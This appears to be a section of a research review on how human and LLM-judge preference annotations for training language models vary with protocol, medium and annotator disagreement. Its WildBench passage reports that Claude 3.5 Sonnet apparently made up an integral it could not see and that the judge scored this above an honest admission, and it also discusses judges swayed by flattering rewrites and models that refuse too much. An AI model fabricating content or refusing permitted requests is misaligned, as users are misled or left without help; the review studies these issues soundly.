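The lead changes sign in all three GPT-3.5 experiments. The differences are tiny in the fine-tuning experiment, but with the different reward model, a version of the older language model RoBERTa, the lead shifts by 9.1 points, which is hard to attribute to sampling error. The last experiment checks whether the training method could explain the difference. In the main study, the ratings-trained reward model learned to predict scores, while the comparison-trained one used the Bradley–Terry loss. Converting the ratings into preference pairs let both models use the same loss, and the pattern remained. This result isn't independent confirmation, because the last two rows share the same comparison-trained model and the same verdicts on it.

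These results are better evidence of a real protocol effect than the table of 500 pairs. Random mistakes in thousands of labels would make a reward model less accurate, but they wouldn't bias it towards the answers that one protocol favours. If each reward model does best under the protocol it was trained on, then the ratings and comparisons must differ systematically. However, GPT-3.5 both supplied the training labels and judged the outcome, so the reward models may have learned quirks that only GPT-3.5 has. Human judges avoid that circularity, but their results are too imprecise to settle the matter. Either way, an evaluation that used only one of the protocols would not have shown that the results depend on the protocol.

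Research on newer LLM judges doesn't clearly favor either protocol. *MENLO* (2025) reports more accurate scores when a judge sees two answers together. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found comparisons far more reliable than scoring against a rubric, although a model's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first. Tripathi and colleagues found separate scores harder to manipulate. Rewriting the losing answer in a more assertive, wordy or flattering style reversed 35% of comparison verdicts and 9% of verdicts based on separate scores.

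### Choosing and pricing

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) demonstrates much more cleanly that the form of a question can change a preference. In this psychology experiment, students saw pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each was worth about $3.95 on average. The students first chose the bet they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

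Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask a higher price for it than for the long shot. Yet 127 of the 173 students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite pattern, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never showed it.

Carelessness can't explain this lopsidedness. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which students had one true preference and sometimes misreported it, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. No combination of error rates could reproduce the results. The model came closest when true preferences were evenly split, but it then predicts equally many reversals in each direction. In the first experiment, 42.5% of responses were reversals towards the long shot and 3.1% towards the safe bet. Reversals persisted when 14 students played for real money after long,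 careful instructions. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, a later study by Lichtenstein and Slovic, found them among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

Their explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually not far enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, and they give the odds more weight.

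In an interview, one student stood by both his choices and his prices even after seeing that they conflicted. He chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but he priced the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550. In the transcript, Lichtenstein and Slovic show how he could lose points as a result. The interviewer could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred and buy that back for 401, leaving him with no bet and 149 fewer points. He saw the point and laughed, but he still said he would be happier playing the safe bet, and he felt that a price below 400 for the long shot would be wrong.

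In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) confirmed that noise isn't the main cause of the reversals. They had people choose repeatedly between a bet and various sums of money, and inferred from these choices what each bet was worth to them. The reversals largely disappeared with the inferred values, but were frequent when the same people stated their prices directly.

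The gambling experiments are only a loose parallel to chatbot ratings. Scoring an answer from 1 to 7 differs from naming a price, and in the earlier work that Lichtenstein and Slovic describe, ratings of a bet's attractiveness depended mainly on the odds, just as choices did. The experiments show that a protocol can systematically change what people appear to prefer, but we can't infer from them that ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers will diverge.

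The reversals between bets suggest a better test than counting mismatches. If a protocol changes what people value, reversals should favour answers with some particular feature, as they favoured long shots among the bets. We can't check this from the two kinds of reversal in the UCLA table, 7.8% and 6.4%, because "answer 1" and "answer 2" are arbitrary labels. Bansal and colleagues did examine length, but chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings didn't rise with length. Sorting the reversals by how closely each answer followed its instructions would have tested their own explanation more directly.

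### Reading and listening

The medium in which annotators receive the answers is also part of the protocol. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) used 100 prompts with two answers each. One group read the answers, and another heard them in a synthetic voice. Both groups read the earlier conversation. About nine people in each group scored every answer on a slider from 1 to 100, then chose the better answer in each pair or declared a tie.

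By average score, the readers and listeners favoured the same answer on 53 of the 100 prompts, which is no better than chance. As in the UCLA study, different people worked under each condition, but here the reliability of each group gives a rough idea of how much agreement to expect. The intraclass correlation for the averaged scores was 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. If the score gaps between paired answers were equally reliable, two groups measuring the same thing would pick the same winner about 78% of the time. The gaps are probably less reliable, because some of the variation in scores comes from differences between prompts. A second group of readers would have provided a firmer baseline.

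The medium also appeared to have a real effect in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants. Listening shifted preferences towards one answer on some prompts and towards the other on others, but favoured neither overall. The groups agreed more when the preferences were strong.

Readers also scored the two answers further apart when they declared a winner, by a median of 34 points compared with 20 for listeners. A developer who converted scores into labels by treating any gap under 30 points as a tie would therefore erase more than half of the listeners' stated preferences but fewer than half of the readers'. Longer answers earned higher scores from both groups, but the increase was about 40% larger for readers, perhaps because they can see at a glance how long an answer is.

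The two groups disagreed most on follow-up questions. On the 40 prompts that made sense only with the previous turn, they favoured different answers 68% of the time, compared with 35% for prompts that stood alone. Developers of speech models often convert text datasets into audio and keep the original preference labels. This evidence suggests that those labels would be a rough guide for self-contained questions but would not be useful for follow-ups.

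## Why annotators disagree in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Agreement rates measure how often annotators disagree but not why, which an evaluator needs to know before deciding what to do about the disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. The public versions had contained only combined labels, but the datasets' creators gave the researchers every annotator's individual judgements.

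### What counts as a diverging pair

MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs. Four people compared each pair, choosing an answer or a tie and marking each choice as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other to get each person's preference, treating a gap of one point as slight and anything larger as significant.

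A pair of answers counts as diverging if annotators favoured opposite answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. By that definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

These percentages depend on how disagreement is defined. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, counted every MultiPref pair with votes on opposite sides, however slight the preferences, and got 45.6%. The percentages also depend on the number of annotators, since each extra person adds a chance of a dissenting vote. Using experts doesn't eliminate disagreement. Two of the four annotators on each MultiPref pair were screened experts, and Jha found that they gave different labels 50.1% of the time.

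Random error alone could produce this much disagreement. At the 16% error rate implied by 73% agreement, four annotators who never call a tie would be unanimous on only half of all pairs. The frequency of diverging pairs is therefore not evidence that people want different things, and showing that they do would require examining the pairs themselves.

### Ten causes in four classes

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten types. One pair can have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

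| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
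| Errors | Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words of factors to consider, while the other wrote 53 words saying that it depends on the recipient. Annotators also disagree when prompts are underspecified. Given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software), one model described itself as a robust, scalable server, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Refusals are another cause. When asked what concepts a video game about overthrowing the US government might include, one model declined to answer and the other suggested some.

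The mix of causes depends on the prompts. Disagreements about refusals are common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, and rare in HelpSteer2.

Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed on the causes. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. This measure is strict, because it counts "verbosity" and "verbosity and format" as a mismatch. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. Samples this small leave a margin of error of around ten points or more on a share such as 38%.

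Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste, not annotator error. This is plausible, but the table can't establish it. The "errors" row covers mistakes in the models' answers, such as invented facts. Disagreement over an answer with such a mistake could be noise, if one annotator missed the mistake, or a difference in preference, if both noticed it and one cared less. No row covers annotators who misread an answer or clicked the wrong button.

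The causes of disagreement are also inferred from reading the pairs. Two answers to one prompt often differ in length, so verbosity can seem to explain nearly any disagreement, even one caused by an annotator's mistake. Labelling a sample of agreed pairs in the same way would help test this explanation. If 38% of those also differed markedly in verbosity, the figure for diverging pairs would be little evidence that verbosity causes disagreement. It would also help to have the same annotators judge the pairs again, because disagreements that come from taste should persist, unlike those that come from mistakes.

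### Confident scores for divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues next tested how standard reward models score such pairs. They trained models on each dataset, using either the majority label or every individual label, and tested them on 500 pairs held back from training. Ideally, a reward model would give two answers very different scores when annotators agree on which is better and similar scores when they disagree.

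The standard models gave similar score gaps to diverging pairs and agreed pairs. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on agreed pairs, 1.34 points apart on pairs where annotators felt strongly on both sides, and 0.86 points apart on pairs that most annotators called a tie. The gap for divided pairs was therefore closer to the gap for agreed pairs than to the gap for ties. Training on every label made the models less decisive about agreed pairs as well as divided ones.

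A likely reason is that the two answers in a diverging pair often differ sharply. A reward model that has learned that longer answers win on average will score the two necklace answers very differently, and the same difference in length may have divided the annotators.

An LLM judge behaved similarly. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed on a winner, but only 42.6% of pairs they agreed were ties. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner less often when annotators disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%), though this difference disappeared when annotators on both sides had strong preferences.

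If three annotators in four prefer an answer, picking that answer is a fair summary. But when the judge resolves a whole class of disputes in the same direction, every model with the opposite policy loses points. In MultiPref's diverging pairs where one answer complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant answer in 68% and the refusal in 18%, with the rest tied. When both answers refused, it favoured the one that urged the user to seek professional help over the one that simply stated an inability to comply. For ambiguous prompts from another dataset, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and answers that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94.

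### Predicting a mean and a variance

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts both how much people will like an answer and how much they will disagree about it.

1. For each answer, the model predicts a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ. Together they describe a bell curve of possible opinions.

2. An annotator's preference depends on the difference between a reward drawn from A's curve and one drawn from B's. That difference has mean μA − μB and variance

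   σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

   where ρ allows for people judging similar answers alike. During training, ρ rises with the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

3. Fixed thresholds turn the difference into a label. Anything between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and a larger one is a significant preference. The area under the curve in each region is the predicted share of annotators who will give that label.

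4. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares match the labels that all the annotators gave, with no majority vote.

5. The answer with the higher mean is the predicted winner. To detect disagreement, the developer computes |μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB), with λ tuned on separate data. A low value means that the answers are close on average, that opinions of them vary widely, or both.

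Suppose two answers have equal means and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.25, the model predicts that 84% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will significantly prefer either answer. If both are 1, it predicts that 28% will call a tie, 14% will significantly prefer A, and 14% will significantly prefer B. A Bradley–Terry model would give the answers equal scores in both cases.

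Zhang and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, the new model scored 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. On HelpSteer2, the scores were 0.582 and 0.482. The new model predicted individual annotators' choices about as accurately as the standard model, at 66% on MultiPref.

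Still, 0.615 is weak for a tool used to decide which items to throw away. In MultiPref, 11% of pairs have significant preferences on both sides. If a developer removed the 11% of pairs that the detector rated most divisive, only about one in five of those removed would have such preferences, assuming the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for pairs with and without them.

Later work found two weaknesses in this kind of model. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) proved that choices between two answers can't fix the scale of the means and variances, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. In their tests, a plain model of this type also did about as well as Bradley–Terry. The thresholds in Zhang and colleagues' version do fix the scale, because doubling them both would push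 more annotators past the 1.5 mark. That may be partly why it beat an older version without thresholds, which scored 0.549 on MultiPref.

Fang and colleagues' solution is to add labels for whether each answer meets a low quality threshold and whether it meets a high one. These labels raised the *RewardBench* accuracy of models trained on MultiPref from 73% to between 78% and 82%. But the labels came from other reward models and LLM judges, so some of the gain may come from what those models had already learned about quality.

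The other weakness of a bell curve is that it has a single peak, so it can't represent an answer that half the annotators rate 1 and half rate 5. Wang, He and colleagues replaced the curve with a model that generates many sample scores for each answer, which can form several clusters. The samples formed separate clusters for 63% of the HelpSteer2 answers that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of the answers on which annotators were within one point of each other. Separate clusters therefore don't reliably show that annotators disagree about an answer.

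### Divisive prompts in WildBench

Zhang and colleagues used a detector of this kind to search WildBench, a benchmark that takes its prompts from real conversations and has an LLM judge score the answers. Their detector, related to the mean-and-variance model, predicts the share of annotators who would give each rating from 1 to 5. Its AUROC on HelpSteer2 was 0.648, slightly better than that model's. For each answer, they multiplied the predicted chance of a 1 by the predicted chance of a 5. They then ranked the prompts by the average of this product over answers from five leading models.

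They then read the 50 top-ranked prompts, about 5% of the benchmark. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge scored the complying answer higher every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of those, one model asked the user to clarify, and that model lost in five of the six.

One of the three highest-ranked prompts was a request for a story in which two video-game characters fight, with a flirtatious and violent ending. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the story and scored 8, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined, offered to discuss the characters instead, and scored 4. Reasonable people could disagree about whether declining deserved the lower score.

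Another prompt linked to a picture of an integral and asked for a solution. GPT-4 Turbo replied that it couldn't view images and asked the user to type out the expression. The judge gave this reply a 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the image and stated an integral, and the judge gave it an 8. If Claude had only the link, it made the integral up, and the judge wrongly scored a fabrication above an honest admission. Excluding the prompt as "divisive" would hide that error.

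The ranking only predicts which prompts divide people, so human annotators would have to judge these 50 prompts to establish how many actually do. The models involved are also from 2024, so the scores provide little evidence about today's judges, although evaluators still have to decide what to do with such prompts.

### Should evaluations leave out contested items?

Zhang and colleagues recommend that general evaluations with LLM judges use only items on which annotators largely agree. They want to be fair to models that follow a consistent policy, such as refusing whenever some users would consider compliance unsafe. A benchmark that always rewards compliance penalises these models even though no one has decided that their policy is wrong.

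The filter does raise scores. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation. An LLM judge giving yes-or-no verdicts matched the most popular label 76% of the time when only two of the five had chosen it, and 93% of the time when all five had. When Wang, He and colleagues discarded the 30% of pairs their reward model was least certain about, its accuracy on a test of helpfulness rose from 81% to 88%. In both cases, the score was higher because the test was easier, not because the judge or reward model had improved.

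The filter removes the refusal cases, where people disagree most sharply about what an aligned model should do. Without the 21 WildBench prompts, a model that writes whatever it is asked and a model that declines every doubtful request could get the same score. The filter protects cautious models from an unfair penalty, but it also protects models that refuse far too much.

The gain in fairness is small by comparison. If a model loses four points for refusing on each of 21 prompts, as happened with the story, its average over roughly 1,000 prompts falls by less than 0.1 on a ten-point scale. That could matter between two closely matched models. The four-point difference would be easy to see if the 21 prompts were reported separately.

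Requiring strict agreement can also leave very little to evaluate. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. Raters gave different scores about 85% of the time, so requiring identical ratings would leave about 260 of the 1,761 answers. Which answers remain depends on who the raters are. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, cites a finding that changing who was on a panel changed 14% of its toxicity verdicts.

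Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement in training and found that models trained on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on majority votes. This supports keeping dissenting labels, but less strongly than it seems to, because a majority vote turns about three ratings into one and leaves less training data.

Reporting agreed and contested items separately is better than deleting the contested ones, but the separate results can mislead. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined LLM judges of software documentation and code, and found that they appeared to outperform people on some contested items. But items are classed as contested because their annotators disagreed, so the measured agreement among those annotators is necessarily low, and a rater from outside the panel looks good by comparison. A held-out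 human put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage on contested code summaries. Results for contested items therefore need a human baseline from someone whose ratings weren't used to select those items.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgements per item on open-ended prompts and found that reward models and LLM judges tracked average human scores less well where people disagreed. The same caution applies to this result, because strong disagreement tends to pull averages towards the middle, which leaves less variation for any judge to track.

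### Reporting by group or as a distribution

If an evaluation keeps contested items, it can report results separately for different groups of annotators. Ali and colleagues estimate that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. A single average would hide both differences. Results also depend on who is hired to annotate. Jha found that three LLM judges agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers 4 to 7 points more often than with its experts, so any claim that a judge agrees with humans needs to specify which group of annotators was used.

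Annotators within the same group also disagree. Within the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. A table with one row for women and one for men would still average over most of the disagreement, and readers might conclude from it that each group has a single view.

Reporting the whole distribution of answers avoids this. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing whether a model can predict how particular annotators will respond or how often two of them will disagree. It also warns that evaluators may disagree about which answers are reasonable, in which case a single judge score brings back the majority label. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether an LLM can stand in for human annotators. In its simulations, a model that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, while one that followed the smaller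 group rarely did. The test has variants for representing each perspective.

Estimating how annotators' preferences are split on an item takes many more labels than the four MultiPref collects. If two of the four annotators choose answer A and two choose answer B, the share of all such annotators who would choose A could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. With 25 annotators and a roughly even split, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Few developers could afford 25 labels for every item, but a small set of refusal prompts would be manageable.

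A distribution doesn't determine what the model should do, either. If 60% of people would answer the video-game question and 40% would refuse, a developer still has to pick a policy. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that methods designed for diverse preferences can still select one acceptable answer and discard the others.

### Annotators' discretion

When a developer provides no rule for such cases, annotators set the policy themselves. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare them to judges who interpret vague laws without giving reasons or facing appeal. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had GPT-4o decide which of two answers better fitted each one. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs from two safety datasets, and in those cases an annotator has to decide which principle matters more.

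In other pairs, all the principles that favoured either answer favoured the same one. Human annotators still chose the other answer in 28.9% of these cases in Anthropic's data and in 14 to 20% in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, which is too strong. An annotator may have cared about something absent from the list, such as brevity, or GPT-4o may have misapplied a principle. When GPT-4o chose between the answers, it contradicted the consensus it had found among the principles less than 1% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted GPT-4o's consensus in 7 to 9% of cases, so some of the apparent arbitrariness is disagreement with GPT-4o.

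Buyl and colleagues want datasets to record the reasons for discretionary choices. For the video-game prompt, a one-sentence explanation from each annotator could show whether a vote against the refusal meant "this is harmless fiction", "the refusal was rude" or "I didn't notice that it had refused". A preference label records all three the same way, although the first is a view about policy, the second is a complaint about style and the third is a mistake.

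## Annotators who contradict their own judgements

Researchers can tell a mistake from a preference by asking annotators for a written reason or by asking them the same question again. Two people may never agree on the best flavour of ice cream, as *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out, but each should name the same favourite when asked again. Its researchers knew of no earlier work on hate speech that had checked annotators this way.

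Such checks are also rare in preference data for language models. Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt that annotators' choices always reflect preferences, picked the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets because each happened to include very similar items judged by the same person. Other researchers have tested annotators directly, by secretly swapping the answers they chose or by repeating the question days later.

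### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types, which differ in how much they reveal about what the person wants. Each example comes from PRISM and shows the scores one person gave to the same answer.

| Type | What the annotator is doing | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without having a view | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
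| Constructed preference | Forming a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misreading the answer or the task | A reply that merely repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | Expressing a real attitude, perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

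The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, he reported that people's answers to some political survey questions barely correlated with the answers they gave to the same questions at another time. Many seemed to have no opinion and to offer one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later researchers found that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the results.

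Paul Slovic, one of the two psychologists behind the gambling experiments, contributed most to the idea of a constructed preference. In a 1995 article, he argued that people often have no ready-made ranking of their options and build one when asked, using whichever considerations seem relevant at the time. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when the same treatment is described as having a 10% death rate. The considerations may be real, so a constructed preference carries some information, but people may think of different ones if the question is reworded or asked on another day.

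Averaging can recover something useful from constructed preferences but not from non-attitudes. The two can produce identical scores, so Ghafouri and colleagues tell them apart by asking whether the content gave anyone a plausible reason to have a preference. They acknowledge that this is an interpretation.

### Conflicting scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

In PRISM, people from many countries talked to language models and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored requests from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be to fulfil them. Ghafouri and colleagues used software that compares the meaning of texts to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

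Neither figure measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, the software matched only the prompts, not the answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In about half of the pairs, then, an annotator gave different scores to different answers, as annotators are supposed to.

The paper also reports that a typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of their similar pairs, and that the two scores in a pair differed by 23.7 points on average. These figures are very unlikely to come from the same 683 pairs. If only a fifth of those pairs differed by 15 points or more, that fifth would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average to produce the reported average. The figures better fit a much larger pool in the appendix, where 54.9% of 43,933 similar pairs were inconsistent. If that pool also contains many different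 answers to the same prompt, its inconsistency rate is weak evidence that annotators contradict themselves.

Forty-four pairs share the same prompt, answer and model, and their scores differ by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference. All 44 were included because their scores conflicted, so we can't tell how common any of the four types is without knowing how many identical answers received similar scores.

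The classification also depends heavily on content. All 25 non-attitudes concern greetings, thanks or factual questions, because the researchers reasoned that nobody has much of a preference about a correct reply to "Hello". The method therefore almost guarantees the finding that greetings produce non-attitudes. An evaluator could drop greetings from a test and lose little. Only four of the 44 cases involve ethics or politics, although the paper is mainly concerned with judgements about values.

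Some of the cases may have simpler explanations. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which could mean that the annotator never moved the slider. The time between the scores is also unclear. One prompt is a request for a story about chicken and dumplings and homemade biscuits, which few people would type on two separate days, so some of the identical answers may have appeared within a single conversation.

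The PluriHarms figure has a different problem. It comes from just seven pairs of requests, and the researchers considered four of those pairs to be different in ways that matter. They expected a graphic request about animal cruelty, for example, to score higher than a milder one. The 240 cases counted as inconsistent include 106 in which annotators scored the more harmful request over 15 points higher, as expected.

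The researchers considered each of the three remaining pairs to be the same request in different words. For these pairs, 29% of annotators' scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

| Request, worded in two ways | Average scores | Share differing by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
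| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the first two requests, the inconsistencies cancelled out and the averages barely moved. The reactor request is more troubling. One version asked how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asked for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator scored them 100 and 0. Either the wording swayed people or they saw a difference that the researchers did not, since "maximise power output" could sound like ordinary engineering. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. Nobody in PluriHarms scored identical requests twice, so its data also cannot show how many scores would have moved by 30 points with no change in wording.

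### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency in another way. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that annotator's scores

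A ratio near 1 means the annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. A low ratio means the annotator gives similar scores to everything in the theme. No one has to score anything twice, so the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their judgements. An annotator who scores a mild request about animal cruelty 20 and a graphic one 95 gets a higher ratio than one who scores both 95, even though the researchers' criteria call for different scores.

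The more consistent half of the annotators scored requests 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. The upper limit of the scale could produce part of this pattern. Suppose two annotators rank five violent requests in much the same order, but the strict one scores them 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and the lenient one scores them 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The variances are 16 and 200, because the strict annotator can't score above 100. Dividing by the spread of each person's other scores doesn't remove the difference if both score harmless requests near zero.

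To test how removing annotators affects the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and checked whether most of them had scored a request above 50. Compared with draws from the whole group, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 17 changes are 11% of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, but the published figure is 18.6%. That is close to the two counts combined (28 of 150, or 18.7%), though it would also fit 17 changes among about 91 requests.

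The paper does not report how many verdicts change when annotators are removed at random, though some would. If the share of people who consider a request harmful were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the requests, a random half of the 100 annotators would reach a different majority from the full group on about 4% of requests. A single random panel of five would do so on about 16%. Both rates would be higher if many requests divided people evenly. The number of reported changes in excess of this baseline depends on how the simulation combined its draws.

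The 13-point difference in average scores is too large to be due to chance. But strict and lenient annotators may want different things, in which case removing the lenient ones changes the policy without reducing the noise much. The ratio also isn't a very good guide to individuals, because in the researchers' statistical model, differences between annotators account for about a ninth of its unexplained variation, while differences between themes account for about half. The researchers found no demographic or psychological trait that would identify inconsistent annotators in advance.

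A more direct method is to have people repeat some judgements and weight each person by how closely their two sets of answers match. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a dataset about how robots should behave around people, did this by giving every participant the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios twice. This method gives full weight to someone whose views are unusual but consistent.

### Inattention and better noise models

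Inattention, the simplest explanation for conflicting scores, doesn't seem to account for all of them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and judge unambiguous items consistently. They add that the inconsistencies vary with the wording and the type of content, which suggests they aren't purely random.

This reply rules out annotators who click through the whole task without reading, but not lapses, because a person can pass a check and lose focus ten items later. Lapses could also explain the link with content, since annotators are likely to score an answer such as a greeting without much thought. The difference between a lapse and a non-attitude may not matter much to an evaluator in such cases, because neither is worth keeping.

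Another objection is that statistical models can already account for the inconsistency, for example by estimating an error rate for each annotator and a difficulty for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available but argue that the four types need different treatment. A non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains some as long as the framing stays the same. Extra error terms would treat the two as differing only in how noisy they are. They also argue that ordinary noise models handle a bias towards permissive scores poorly, but the strength of that argument depends on the ratio used to support it.

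A noise model can make some of these distinctions if it has the right data. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* presents one that separates four reasons why labels vary, illustrated with judgements of whether remarks are offensive. Two annotators may have different thresholds for offence. A remark may depend so much on context that neither can settle on a label. An annotator who believes that sarcasm is offensive may regularly fail to spot it. An annotator may also make a single slip. The model measures each person's errors against their own standard, using repeated trials and whether the annotator later affirms the earlier label. Without repeated labels, it can't distinguish a slip from a settled view.

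### Swapped choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their answer. The experiment adapts a method published in 2005 by the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues. In that study, participants chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters then secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

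In Wu's version, 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. Half of the comparisons were followed by a new page that normally showed the answer the participant had picked and asked them to justify it. Four of those pages showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading stating that the participant had selected it. The other answer was no longer visible, and there were no A and B labels to check against.

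Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants probably noticed more than they reported. A remark that the displayed answer was poor counted as detection only if the participant also wrote that it was the wrong one.

Wu had language models sort the justifications by which answer they described, then checked the results by hand. In 69 cases, participants described the answer they had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other one. One praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared only in the original choice. In 42 cases, they described the swapped-in answer. The remaining 71 justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", could have applied to either.

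The experiment doesn't show that the first choice was random. Someone could pick the same answer every time they saw the pair and still not notice a swap when one of the two short, unfamiliar texts appeared alone a moment later. Whether people object depends on their memory and their trust in the website as well as their preference. The 69 justifications that matched the original choice suggest that many participants had reasons for it and remembered them. Testing whether the choices were stable would have required showing the pairs again, and Wu lists test–retest stability as future work.

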